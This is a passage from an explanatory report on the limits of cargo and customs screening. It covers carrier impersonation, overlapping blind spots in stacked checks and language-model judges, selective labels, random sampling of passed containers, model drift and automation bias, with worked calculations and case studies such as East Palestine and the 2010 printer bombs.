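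A carrier's risk score can't protect the broker here, because it describes the company whose records went into it. If *r* is the risk of theft with the real company and *q* is the chance that the sender is an impostor who will steal the load, then

$$\text{risk of theft} = (1-q)\,r + q$$

With *r* at 0.1% and *q* at 0.5%, the risk is about 0.6%, six times the score. Choosing a carrier with a lower score can't bring the risk below 0.5% unless impostors are rarer among such carriers. They could well be more common, since a thief has good reason to impersonate a carrier with a good record.

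Verisk owns CargoNet, a service that records cargo thefts. In its review of early 2026, *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape*, Verisk expects the misuse of legitimate carriers' identities to remain central to cargo theft. It calls for identity checks throughout a shipment, from booking to delivery. As controls improve at the stage when a broker assigns the load, Verisk expects criminals to look for weaknesses later in the journey.

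One such weakness is the delivery address. Verisk notes in a later analysis that a criminal who changes the address or contact after pickup can get around controls that cover only the choice of carrier. Even if the carrier is who it claims to be, its driver may deliver the load to the thief's warehouse in good faith. The broker's original checks were correct, but they applied to the original delivery address.

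Thieves can also buy a trucking company instead of impersonating one. They then own it, so a call to the company's registered number confirms the offer and the fourth check passes too. But the years of clean inspections reflect how the previous owners ran the company. A broker could catch this only by asking when the ownership last changed, which isn't part of a safety score. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* reports that non-delivery fraud by recently acquired carriers fell significantly in the second quarter of 2026, particularly in California and Texas, while business email fraud and misdirected shipments held steady.

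### What the theft figures count

Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026) reports that losses in the United States and Canada were 60% higher than in 2024. CargoNet recorded 3,594 supply-chain crimes, almost the same number as the year before, but the average value per theft rose from $202,364 to $273,990. Claims Journal (2026) reports that confirmed thefts rose 18% to 2,646. Multiplying 2,646 by the average value gives the $725 million, so the total apparently leaves out the other recorded incidents and depends heavily on how CargoNet valued the thefts.

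In the second quarter of 2026, incidents fell 26% from a year earlier, to 677, while estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million. Verisk attributes the rise to several multimillion-dollar thefts. Because a few thefts can more than double the total, one quarter's losses are a poor predictor of the next quarter's.

These totals cover all cargo theft and don't measure identity fraud separately. They include loaded trailers stolen by people who never showed anyone a document. They exclude thefts that nobody reported to CargoNet, and they change as late reports arrive. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Surges to Record Levels in 2024* (2025) gave 3,625 incidents for 2024, which Verisk later lowered to 3,607. The company allows for delays in its quarterly comparisons by using the same cut-off date each year. It also sells theft-prevention services, so it has a commercial interest in the problem,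 although it published the fall in incidents as well as the rise in losses.

A broker can't turn 2,646 thefts into a base rate without knowing how many loads moved in the same period, and how many of those were as attractive to thieves as the broker's own. The figures are a good reason to check identities, but they don't give a value for *q*.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

Adding a second check helps only if it catches bad bookings that the first one misses. The hypothetical carrier's model misses 200 of its 1,000 bad bookings. Suppose the carrier buys a second tool that also misses 20% of bad bookings, and opens every container that either tool flags. If the misses are independent, the second tool misses 20% of the 200, and 40 bad bookings get through. If both tools miss the same bookings, all 200 get through.

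$$\text{missed by both} = 1{,}000 \times 0.20 \times \text{share of those misses that the second tool repeats}$$

| Share of the first tool's misses that the second repeats | Missed by both | Found only by the second tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 |
| 20% (independent) | 40 | 160 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 100% | 200 | 0 |

Two tools that each catch 80% of bad bookings could produce any row in the table. Two suppliers can therefore both report their detection rates honestly, and the carrier still can't tell whether it will miss 40 bad bookings or 200. To find out, it has to run both tools on the same set of known bad bookings and count the ones that neither flags.

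Whether the second tool is worth having also depends on the overlap. If the two tools' false flags are independent, the second would flag 5% of the 94,050 good bookings that the first had passed, adding about 4,700 needless inspections. At $500 per inspection and $20,000 per miss, finding 160 more bad containers would save $3.2 million and cost about $2.4 million in inspections. Finding only 100 more would save $2 million at almost the same cost. To cover its inspection costs, the second tool has to find at least 121 of the 200 bad containers the first missed, and more once its own price is counted. Tools that share their misses may also share many false flags, which would lower the cost. If the tools were identical, the second would add no inspections and find no more bad containers.

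Opening a container only when both tools flag it has the opposite effect. With independent errors, false flags would fall from 4,950 to about 250, but the carrier would find only 640 bad containers and miss 360. A buyer who hears that a system uses "two layers of checks" should ask whether one flag is enough to stop a shipment.

Two tools that read the same cargo description are likely to share blind spots, even if one is a keyword filter and the other a machine-learning model. A second check that uses other evidence, such as the container's weight or a call to the supposed manufacturer, is more likely to catch what the first missed. Even then, a miss rate measured on ordinary shipments may not hold against someone who has studied both checks and prepared a shipment to pass them.

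### One language model checking another

Companies that use a language model to read documents sometimes have a second model validate the result. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make different mistakes. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

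| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

Suppose a company compares the answers of two Helm models and sends every disagreement to a clerk. Of 100 questions that both models get wrong, the clerk would see about 40. On the other 60, the models would give the same wrong answer, so it would look confirmed.

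When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

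Random guessing is a low standard of comparison because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Two people who had never met would also agree on more than a third of their errors. The paper acknowledges that its measure treats all wrong answers alike. This limitation matters for explaining why the models make the same errors, but much less to a company that wants to catch those errors, because the second model misses a tempting wrong answer whatever made it tempting.

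The researchers also used some models as judges, marking other models' answers right if they matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted errors they shared. They underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they marked wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues conclude that users should test each combination of model and judge against known correct answers. For a freight company, that means using a sample of documents that a person has checked without seeing either model's answer.

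The 60% figure can't go into the table of stacked checks because it is the share of joint errors on which two models gave the same wrong answer. The table requires the share of one tool's misses that the other repeats. On a yes-or-no question such as "does this booking look suspicious?", two models that are both wrong always agree, because there is only one wrong answer. The study also used leaderboard questions rather than freight documents, and models no newer than early 2025. It gives good reason to doubt that two models are independent, but a carrier can't use it to estimate how many bad bookings both will pass.

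Correlated errors can also harm honest companies. In a separate test, the researchers simulated firms that used language models to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but every broker's software could similarly reject a small trucking company for one unusual but harmless feature of its record.

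Having a second model read the same document does not raise the level of validation. If a shipper writes "toys" on the invoice for a container of fireworks, two models that read the invoice perfectly will both output "toys".

### The Cargo Safety Program

When competing companies share one screening tool, a blind spot in it can spread across an industry. The World Shipping Council launched its Cargo Safety Program on 15 September 2025. The Maritime Executive's *World Shipping Council Launches Cargo Safety Program to Prevent Fires* (2025) describes the program as combining AI-powered cargo screening with common inspection standards to find high-risk shipments before loading. According to PortNews, carriers with more than 70% of the world's container capacity had joined at launch.

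The tool uses technology from the National Cargo Bureau, a US cargo inspection organisation. It screens bookings, not cargo, and staff at each carrier decide which alerts justify a physical inspection. Only that inspection can establish that the goods match the papers. Without one, a pass means either that the booking's text and pattern raised no alert or that staff decided the alert didn't justify opening the container.

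A dangerous container can therefore get through at any of three steps. Suppose the tool flags 80% of bad bookings, staff send 90% of those for inspection, and inspectors find the goods in 90% of the containers they open. The program would stop

$$0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \approx 65\%$$

of bad bookings. These percentages are invented, but they show why a detection rate for the software alone would overstate the protection.

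PortNews' account of the launch doesn't give a detection rate, a false positive rate or the number of dangerous containers found. Neither does the *World Shipping Council Agreement*, the US Federal Maritime Commission's record of what the shipping lines may do together. Figures may exist elsewhere, and carriers may have their own, but a customer who has seen only these descriptions can't calculate how likely a shipment that passes is to be dangerous.

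The Federal Maritime Commission's record describes a possible source of better evidence. An amendment that took effect in September 2023 allowed the lines to run a common screening tool and to keep databases of shippers and inspection companies that meet minimum safety standards. Another, in effect since 13 April 2026, lets them keep databases of incidents in which someone identified undeclared or non-compliant goods. Permission to keep an incident database doesn't show that one exists yet. If one exists, the lines could combine it with a count of inspected alerts to estimate how often an alert leads to a find. They could not calculate the detection rate from it, because it would not include goods that went unidentified.

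A shared screening tool gives a small line screening that it might not be able to build, and a pattern found by one carrier could help protect the others. But a dishonest shipper who learns which wording gets past the tool can use that wording with every line that relies on it. When each line had its own filter, a booking that got past one might still have failed at the next. Lines that keep their own checks alongside the shared tool preserve some of that protection, particularly if those checks use information that isn't in the booking.

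### Ten readings below the alarm level

Simple instruments can leave as much unproven as AI. On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars left the track, including 11 tank cars of hazardous materials, and the evacuation affected about 2,100 residents. The railroad's trackside detectors measured bearing temperatures by infrared and compared them with fixed limits and simple trends, without using AI.

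The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024) lists the readings from the last 11 detectors, over about 120 miles. At the first nine, the bearing was between 21°F and 44°F hotter than the surrounding air. A sound bearing usually measures 20°F to 25°F above it. The last three readings were:

| Time | Detector | Temperature above the air | Response of the system |
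|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 38°F | None |
| 8:13 pm | Salem, about 11 miles later | 103°F | Non-critical alert to a monitoring desk |
| 8:52 pm | East Palestine, about 19 miles later | 253°F | Critical alarm to the crew and the desk |

The system sent an alarm straight to the crew only above 200°F. Between 170°F and 200°F, or if a bearing was 115°F hotter than its partner on the same axle, it sent a non-critical alert to the desk. It could also alert the desk to a rising trend or a sudden jump, as it did at Salem. But the railroad's rules did not require the crew to stop and inspect the train after such an alert. The one analyst on duty, who was dealing with critical alarms on three other trains, didn't notice it.

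The crew therefore heard nothing at Salem, as at Sebring, and could not tell a reading of 38°F from one of 103°F. When the critical alarm reached them at about 8:53 pm, the engineer was already slowing the train for a red signal, and the bearing failed within about a minute.

Investigators tested the detectors at Sebring, Salem and East Palestine and found that they worked as intended. Yet a security camera at Salem had filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing at the moment the detector recorded 103°F. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, said the Salem reading was not accurate, partly because heat from a burning bearing can take a while to reach the outside, where the detector measures it (Fortune, 2024). The detector could therefore have measured the surface correctly even though the surface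 temperature was a poor indication of what was happening inside.

More detectors of the same type would share that weakness, although closer spacing would give them more chances to catch the rise. Another reason the nine earlier readings added little protection is that a bearing can be sound at one detector and burning at the next. The pass at Sebring was evidence about the bearing at 7:47 pm, and it became less useful with every mile. Railroads later promised closer spacing and a lower alarm level of 170°F, but Fortune reports that these changes would probably not have altered the outcome at East Palestine. The reading at Salem was 67°F below that level.

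### The parcel at East Midlands Airport

In October 2010, Saudi intelligence warned other governments about two parcels on their way from Yemen to Chicago, and gave them the tracking numbers. One was on a UPS cargo plane that had landed at East Midlands Airport in England. British officers took the parcel off the plane and examined the printer inside, using equipment and searches that did not involve AI, but found no explosives and cleared it. The other parcel was in Dubai, where officials found a bomb in the toner cartridge of a printer. The officers in England then examined their printer again and found a similar bomb. The Metropolitan Police said in November that this bomb could have exploded over the eastern seaboard of the United States.

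The bomb contained PETN, an explosive that gives off so little vapour that it is hard for dogs and vapour detectors to find. Packed into a cartridge, the powder can also look much like toner on an X-ray. Vapour detection and X-rays use different evidence, so they would normally make a strong combination, but whoever built this bomb had chosen a material and a hiding place that were difficult for both.

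The warning also changed how much a clean search could reassure the officers. Suppose the parcel had an 80% chance of containing a bomb, given the warning, and a search finds half of all bombs hidden this well. Before the search, the odds of a bomb are 4 to 1. A clean result is half as likely with a bomb as without one, so the odds fall to 2 to 1, which still leaves a 67% chance. For an ordinary parcel with a risk of one in a million, the same clean result would leave a risk of about one in two million. Only the ordinary parcel would have been safe to put back on the plane after the same search.

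Nobody had proven the sender's identity either. Yemeni police traced and arrested a student whose details were on the shipping papers, then released her after the shipping agent said she was not the woman who had handed in the parcels.

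## Measure what the system misses

A carrier that opens only flagged containers learns how often its flags are right, but not how often its passes are wrong. Over 100,000 bookings, the hypothetical carrier would record 5,750 inspections and 800 finds. Those records put its precision at 13.9%, but they fit very different numbers of missed containers:

| Bad bookings among passes | Detection rate | Miss rate among passes |
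|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 0.21% |
| 800 | 50% | 0.85% |
| 7,200 | 10% | 7.6% |

This is the problem of selective labels, in which the carrier knows the outcome only for cases that someone chose to inspect. Opening more flagged containers wouldn't help, because their expected results are the same in every row of the table.

### Retraining on the model's own choices

Selective labels also affect what a model learns. Suppose some dishonest shippers describe batteries as "electronic parts", and others describe fireworks as "toys" in otherwise ordinary paperwork. The model flags the first group and passes the second. Inspectors find the batteries, and the supplier retrains the model on the results. The model gets better at finding batteries but learns nothing about the fireworks, because nobody opened those containers. Its precision could rise every year while more fireworks get through. If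 the carrier records every uninspected container as clean, retraining also teaches the model that bookings like those for the fireworks are safe.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) examines the same problem in insurance. It shows that if an insurer always investigates the claims most likely to be fraudulent, its estimates may never settle on the true pattern of fraud, however many claims it investigates. The paper proposes choosing claims partly at random, giving more suspicious claims a higher chance of selection.

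### How many passes to open

The remedy is to open a random sample of passed containers. If the miss rate among passes is *m*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen passes are all clean is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With any higher miss rate, the sample would have contained at least one bad container more than 95% of the time. For the carrier's 94,250 passes and 800 finds, clean samples of different sizes give these limits:

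| Random passes opened, all clean | Upper bound on miss rate | Most bad bookings missed | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,828 | 22% |
| 300 | 1% | 943 | 46% |
| 1,430 | 0.21% | 198 | 80% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 94 | 89% |

After 300 clean inspections, the upper bound on the miss rate is still 1%, the same as the carrier's base rate before any screening. Lowering the bound to 0.21% takes about 1,430 clean inspections.

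The carrier shouldn't expect that result, though. Its true miss rate is 0.21%, so a random sample of 1,430 passed containers will contain about three bad ones on average, with only a 5% chance of none. If the carrier finds one, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to about 4.7/*n*. If it finds three, the bound rises to about 7.8/*n*, or 0.54% for this sample. To show that the miss rate is below some limit, a company needs either a model whose miss rate is well below it or a much larger sample.

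### Estimating the detection rate

If a random sample of *n* passes contains *k* bad containers, the carrier can scale that result up to all its passes:

$$\text{detection rate} \approx \frac{\text{bad among flags}}{\text{bad among flags} + \text{passes} \times k/n}$$

Suppose inspectors open 5,000 of the 94,250 containers the system passed and find 10 bad ones. The estimated number of misses is 94,250 × 10/5,000, or about 189. The system caught 800 bad containers, so its estimated detection rate is 800/989, or 81%. Because inspectors found only 10 bad containers, the 95% range for the misses is wide, from about 90 to 347, and the detection rate could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

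Each of these inspections costs $500 and prevents only about $42 in losses on average. The whole sample costs $2.5 million, nearly as much as opening all the flagged containers. A carrier could spread the cost over several years if its trade is stable, or lines that share a screening tool could pool their random inspections.

Sampling some groups more heavily also makes the estimate slightly more precise. In the carrier's reliability table, 110 of the 200 misses are among the 10,000 bookings with a score of 1%. If inspectors open 1,400 of those and 3,600 of the lowest-scoring bookings, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 60 to 52. The carrier then has to scale up the results for each group separately, because combining them first would overstate the miss rate.

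These calculations assume that a computer picks the containers and that nobody can exempt one because the shipper is a good customer. They also assume that inspectors find the goods in every bad container they open. If they find them in only 80%, the bound for a clean sample rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*.

### The US Automated Targeting System

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) introduced the Automated Targeting System (ATS) in 1999 to help officers decide which cargo to examine. In *Supply Chain Security* (2012), GAO audited the part of ATS that scores sea shipments for threats to national security. This part was a points system of the kind described earlier, not AI. It gave shipments points for signs such as a possible match to a known terrorist, an earlier violation or a missing address, and classed them as low, medium or high risk based on those points.

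Officers had to review the data for every medium-risk and high-risk shipment. They had to hold high-risk shipments for examination unless further research removed the concern, and they could choose other shipments to examine. In fiscal year 2011, about 13.4 million containers arrived at US seaports, and CBP scanned 4.13% of them with X-rays or gamma rays.

CBP had never found a terrorist weapon in a container, so it had no true cases to test the score on. In 2006, a consulting firm defined substitute cases as shipments with materials or behaviour thought to resemble those of a terrorist shipment. Nobody could check whether the resemblance was real. In 2012, CBP was still revising its definition of a threat.

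From summer 2011 to spring 2012, CBP found such a substitute threat in some of the examined shipments. ATS had rated only 6.3% of the shipments with a threat as high-risk, and the other 93.7% as medium or low risk. It had rated 3.6% of the examined shipments without a threat as high-risk. A high-risk rating was only about 1.75 times as common among shipments with a threat as among those without one, compared with 16 times for a flag from the hypothetical carrier's model.

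Selective labels distort these figures. CBP examined most high-risk shipments but few others, so the count omits threats that passed unexamined, and the 6.3% probably overstates the detection rate across all shipments. The 1.75 may understate how well the score separated threats from harmless cargo, because officers used their own research to choose which lower-rated shipments to examine. If they chose well, those shipments contained more threats than a random selection would have.

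CBP began using this version of the rules in early 2011, after considering five alternatives. It had estimated how many shipments each would rate as high-risk, and therefore how much work each would create, but it couldn't show GAO that its choice was more accurate than the runner-up or the old version. It first measured the new version's accuracy in the summer of 2012, 18 months later, to prepare for a conference on the next update. The old version's detection rate had been about 20%, and the new one's was generally below 10%, but CBP had changed how it measured detection in between, so nobody could tell whether the score had become worse.

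CBP also had a programme that picked shipments for examination at random. GAO had recommended this in 2004 so that CBP could compare random examinations with those chosen through ATS. In 2006, CBP still couldn't make that comparison because it had no automated way to combine the two sets of results. In 2008, it introduced a system to record examination findings.

Random examinations can measure common violations, but not a threat this rare. Suppose CBP had randomly chosen the roughly 550,000 containers it scanned in 2011, and a scan never missed a weapon. Finding none would put the upper bound on the share of containers carrying a weapon at about 1 in 184,000, which still allows for about 73 weapons among 13.4 million containers. This is a good reason to have some checks that don't depend on the score. About 99% of containers arriving by sea already passed through radiation detectors before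 leaving the port.

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which were to test new versions for accuracy before adopting them and to set performance targets and check against them regularly. It expected to finish this work by September 2013. In January 2025, GAO reported that the department had still not fully assessed its approach to securing ships and maritime cargo. GAO recommended that the Coast Guard set measurable goals, according to Maritime Professional's *New GAO Report addresses Maritime Cargo Security* (2025). That summary doesn't discuss the accuracy of the ATS score, so it doesn't show whether CBP fixed the problems from 2012. The 6.3% figure applies to one version of the rules in one year.

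### Spending some inspections on learning

A customs service can also use random inspections to teach its model about fraud that it doesn't yet recognise. Researchers call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means inspecting the most suspicious cases. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) tested a combination of the two on import records from three unnamed African countries. Customs there had inspected nearly everything, so the researchers knew the outcome even for goods that a more selective service would have let through.

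The researchers simulated a customs service that cut its inspection rate from 100% to 10% over a few weeks and then kept it there for years. Each week, DATE, the customs model described earlier, selected declarations to inspect, and the researchers retrained it using only the results of those inspections. In a second simulation, they replaced a tenth of the model's selections with random ones. The table shows the extra tax collected as a share of the most that the same number of inspections could have raised.

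| Country | Declarations | Share illicit | Model's choices only | One-tenth random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, the model that learned only from its own choices did little better than chance, which would raise about 10% of the revenue by inspecting 10% of goods. The random inspections themselves brought in only about 1% of the revenue, so nearly all of the improvement came from what the model learned from them. Trade in country T had changed a lot. From 2017, for example, a third country replaced the two main sources of one group of goods.

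Kim and colleagues also tried filling the exploratory tenth with varied cases for which the model's predictions were uncertain. In country T, this raised the result only from 56.7% to between 57.5% and 57.7%. Simple random selection is more useful for most companies, because they can also use the same inspections to estimate the miss rate. A sample selected for variety and uncertainty would need a correction for how the cases were chosen before it could be used for that estimate.

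### What exploration costs

Exploration doesn't always help. In a follow-up with a fourth country, C, and a simpler model, *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) compared different shares of random inspections. The best share was 10% in country T and 20% in country C. In countries M and N, it was best not to explore at all. The inspection rate was again 10%, except in country M, where it was 2%.

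In country C, using 20% of inspections to explore gave worse results at first and better results only from 2018, two years into the data, so a manager who judged it after one year would have stopped it. In countries M and N, the researchers also tried a method that adjusts the share of exploration automatically. Over the whole period, this method collected about 9% less revenue than pure targeting in country M and 4% less in country N.

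The benefit was clearest for importers that were new to the model. In country T, the automatic method collected 13.2% of the possible revenue from these importers, compared with 1.1% for pure targeting. In country C, it collected 39.5% after 2018, compared with 34.6% for pure targeting.

In the short term, 200 extra random inspections cost the hypothetical carrier $100,000 if it has enough inspectors. If it can inspect only 2,000 containers, it must move those 200 inspections from bookings with a score of 10%, where inspectors would have found about 20 bad containers, to the remaining bookings, where they will find about one. The carrier then finds about 19 fewer bad containers and loses about $380,000 more, and the sample is still too small to measure its miss rate well. A carrier that short of inspectors may be better off hiring more before it starts random inspections.

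Advice on the right share varies with the aim. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) recommends spending 20–50% of the labelling budget on exploration to detect change. A customs service also has to raise revenue, so starting at about 10% and reviewing the results after two years seems reasonable if its trade is changing.

### Learning from uninspected shipments

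Singh, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *GraphFC*, take another approach to the shortage of outcomes. Their model links declarations that share an importer or a tariff code, so it can learn from the uninspected ones as well. They gave it the outcomes for a random 5% of past declarations in each of three countries, then tested it on the most recent year. If customs inspected the 5% of goods that the model ranked highest, it would catch these shares of illicit declarations:

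| Country | DATE | GraphFC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.9% | 11.8% |
| B | 11.5% | 40.5% |
| C | 24.9% | 28.2% |

The improvement is large in country B, modest in C and absent in A, although a variant of the model reached 15.2% in A. In data from country B, Singh and colleagues also found that conventional models worked about equally well when customs inspected more than 30% of goods, but got much worse below that. About 72% of the 90 countries in their survey inspect less than 30%.

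The study doesn't test exploratory inspection. Its 5% of known outcomes were a random sample, which a service relying on targeted inspections lacks. Results could be worse if the only known outcomes came from cases an older model had picked.

### How a good score goes bad

Even a carefully tested score can become inaccurate through drift, a change over time in the cases, the base rate or the link between data and outcome. Some drift is predictable. Fireworks shipments rise before certain holidays, so a carrier should compare December with the previous December rather than with June. A new route can also cause drift if it brings the model thousands of shippers who were not in its training data.

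A simple measure of change in the cases is the non-intersection distance. The carrier sorts its bookings into groups, for example by route, and compares the share in each group in two periods, *P* and *Q*:

$$d = 1 - \sum_i \min(P_i, Q_i)$$

If three routes had 50%, 30% and 20% of bookings last year and have 40%, 30% and 30% this year, the distance between the two years is 1 − (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2), or 0.1, because a tenth of the bookings have shifted from the first route to the third. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) uses this measure on US tax-audit data. The distance from one year to the next was mostly constant, but much larger between 2011 and 2013. A model that had been losing accuracy slowly could have lost it quickly in that period.

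Cases can change without making the risk score worse. Mai and colleagues calculated a drift score from 0 to 1 by comparing each new batch of declarations with the previous four weeks. It was about 0.3 in country T and rose from 0.05 to 0.2 in country C in 2018, when exploration began to help there. But it was also about 0.2 by the end in country N, where exploration didn't help. In country C after 2018, the correlation between the drift score and the revenue from pure targeting was only −0.23. A high drift score is a reason to look more closely, but a poor basis for deciding automatically when to retrain.

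Significance tests are no better at this, because with 100,000 bookings they will detect changes too small to matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for a change was highly significant but no change mattered in practice.

Drift can also be invisible in the data. If a toy exporter starts packing fireworks under the same description, its bookings look the same as before. Solozobov simulated this kind of change in 1.37 million loan records by altering the outcomes and leaving the applications alone. The readings on all four monitors stayed the same because the monitors don't use outcomes. The test shows that steady readings on a dashboard aren't evidence that a model still works.

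### Shippers who learn the threshold

A dishonest shipper can also cause drift deliberately. It might send a few harmless containers under different descriptions, see which ones the carrier opens, and describe the real cargo in the wording least likely to prompt an inspection. Kim and colleagues expect some importers to reverse-engineer a customs model in this way, and their method switches to random selection when the model's recent results become unreliable. *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* simulated card fraudsters who changed their behaviour to avoid detection. A system that used some of its checks for exploration did better than commonly used models that don't update during use.

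Random inspections mean that shippers gain less by getting bad containers past the model. If the carrier opens a random 2% of the containers that the model clears, a shipper who gets 50 bad containers past the model has a 64% chance of having at least one opened.

Random samples of passed containers also help to explain a fall in finds. Suppose the carrier's finds drop from 800 to 400 in a year. Half of the shippers behind those 800 finds may have given up, or they may have learned to write better paperwork, in which case the model now misses 600 containers instead of 200. The inspection records for flagged containers look the same either way, but a random sample of 1,430 passed containers would contain about three bad ones in the first case and nine in the second.

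### Outcomes that arrive late

Companies discover some misses only after a delay. Solozobov writes that a lender or payment company usually waits 30 to 180 days to learn whether a fraud decision was right. Cargo claims can also arrive long after delivery. If only 40% of the losses from a month's loads are known after 30 days, last month's losses will look 60% lower than they were. A company should therefore compare each month's loads at the same age, for example after 90 days, and leave out months that haven't reached that age.

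### What to watch

No single signal covers every kind of drift, so a company needs several.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bookings flagged, and spread of scores | A changed mix of bookings or a broken data feed | Offenders whose bookings look the same as before |
| Share of new shippers, routes and products | Cases unlike those the model learned from | Known shippers who change their behaviour |
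| Precision of flags | A change in the base rate, or evasion | Anything among the passes |
| Finds in random passes | Misses of any kind | Sudden changes, because finds are rare |
| Fires, claims and other people's finds in passed cargo | Real misses | Misses that caused no trouble |

Some signals concern individual companies. *Technology-centric and Data-Driven Customs Risk Management for Supply Chain Security* (Vijayakumar, 2025) includes two models for such signals in its list of tools available to customs services. One is designed to detect sudden surges in trade, and the other to detect importers who "hop", or change their behaviour abnormally on some measure.

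A change in precision also shows up sooner than a change in the miss rate. The carrier opens about 480 flagged containers a month and finds about 67 bad ones, with a standard error of about 8, so a month with only 45 finds would be unusual enough to investigate. The 1,430 random inspections a year come to only about 120 a month, which will usually find nothing even if the miss rate doubles. The carrier should therefore review precision monthly and the miss rate once or twice a year.

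Some events should lead to a new check without waiting for the next review:

- The supplier changes the model, its rules or its training data.
- The carrier opens a route, takes on a large group of new shippers or changes its booking form.
- A new regulation changes what shippers must declare.
- A passed container causes a fire or turns out to hold undeclared dangerous goods.
- Another carrier or an authority reports a new method of concealment.

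When the supplier changes the model, the carrier can compare the two versions with fewer inspections by running both on the same bookings and opening only containers on which they disagree. Suppose the new version drops 1,000 of the old flags and adds 1,000 others. Inspectors open a random 200 from each group and find 30 bad containers among the dropped bookings and 12 among the added ones. The new version would catch about 90 fewer bad containers for the same number of inspections, with a standard error of about 30, so the carrier should keep the old one.

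## How people over-trust and ignore scores

The calculations so far assume that staff open every container the model flags. In practice, a clerk might release a container because the screen shows a pass, even though the booking lists a pool chemical that can catch fire. Or the clerk might never look at passed bookings. After weeks of false flags, the clerk might dismiss a true one, or overrule a model that is right more often than he is.

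Trusting a wrong pass and failing to look where there is no alert are both forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking or to overlook problems it does not report. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the usual definition, in which people make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the system and an omission error when they miss a problem because the system failed to detect it.

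### Following a wrong suggestion

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

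| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

They all had the mammogram in front of them, so they had the information they needed to disagree. The table does not show how well they would have done without suggestions, and correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column. The suggestions also came from the researchers, not from a real product.

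Other studies found smaller effects. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites one in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. In another, faulty alerts in prescribing software led to more prescribing errors overall.

### Why people miss rare things

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in an artificial baggage search. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's team repeated the test in 2007 with realistic X-ray images of bags, and volunteers missed 20% of the targets when half the bags contained one and 46% when 2% did.

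Training does not remove the problem. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it among US airport screeners. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* (Hopkin) describes screeners checking five sets of bags, with banned objects common only in the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, although practice might explain part of it.

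*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not measurably change. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. It may overstate this shift in threshold, because smaller studies found larger shifts, a pattern that publication bias can produce.

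A standard model of detection shows why a careful person might behave this way. Suppose suspiciousness follows a bell curve for both good and bad images, and the bad ones average *d′* standard deviations higher. If *b* is the base rate and the searcher wants to report every image with at least a probability *t* of being bad, the right cut-off, in standard deviations above the average good image, is

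$$\frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{1-b}{b}\times\frac{t}{1-t}\right)$$

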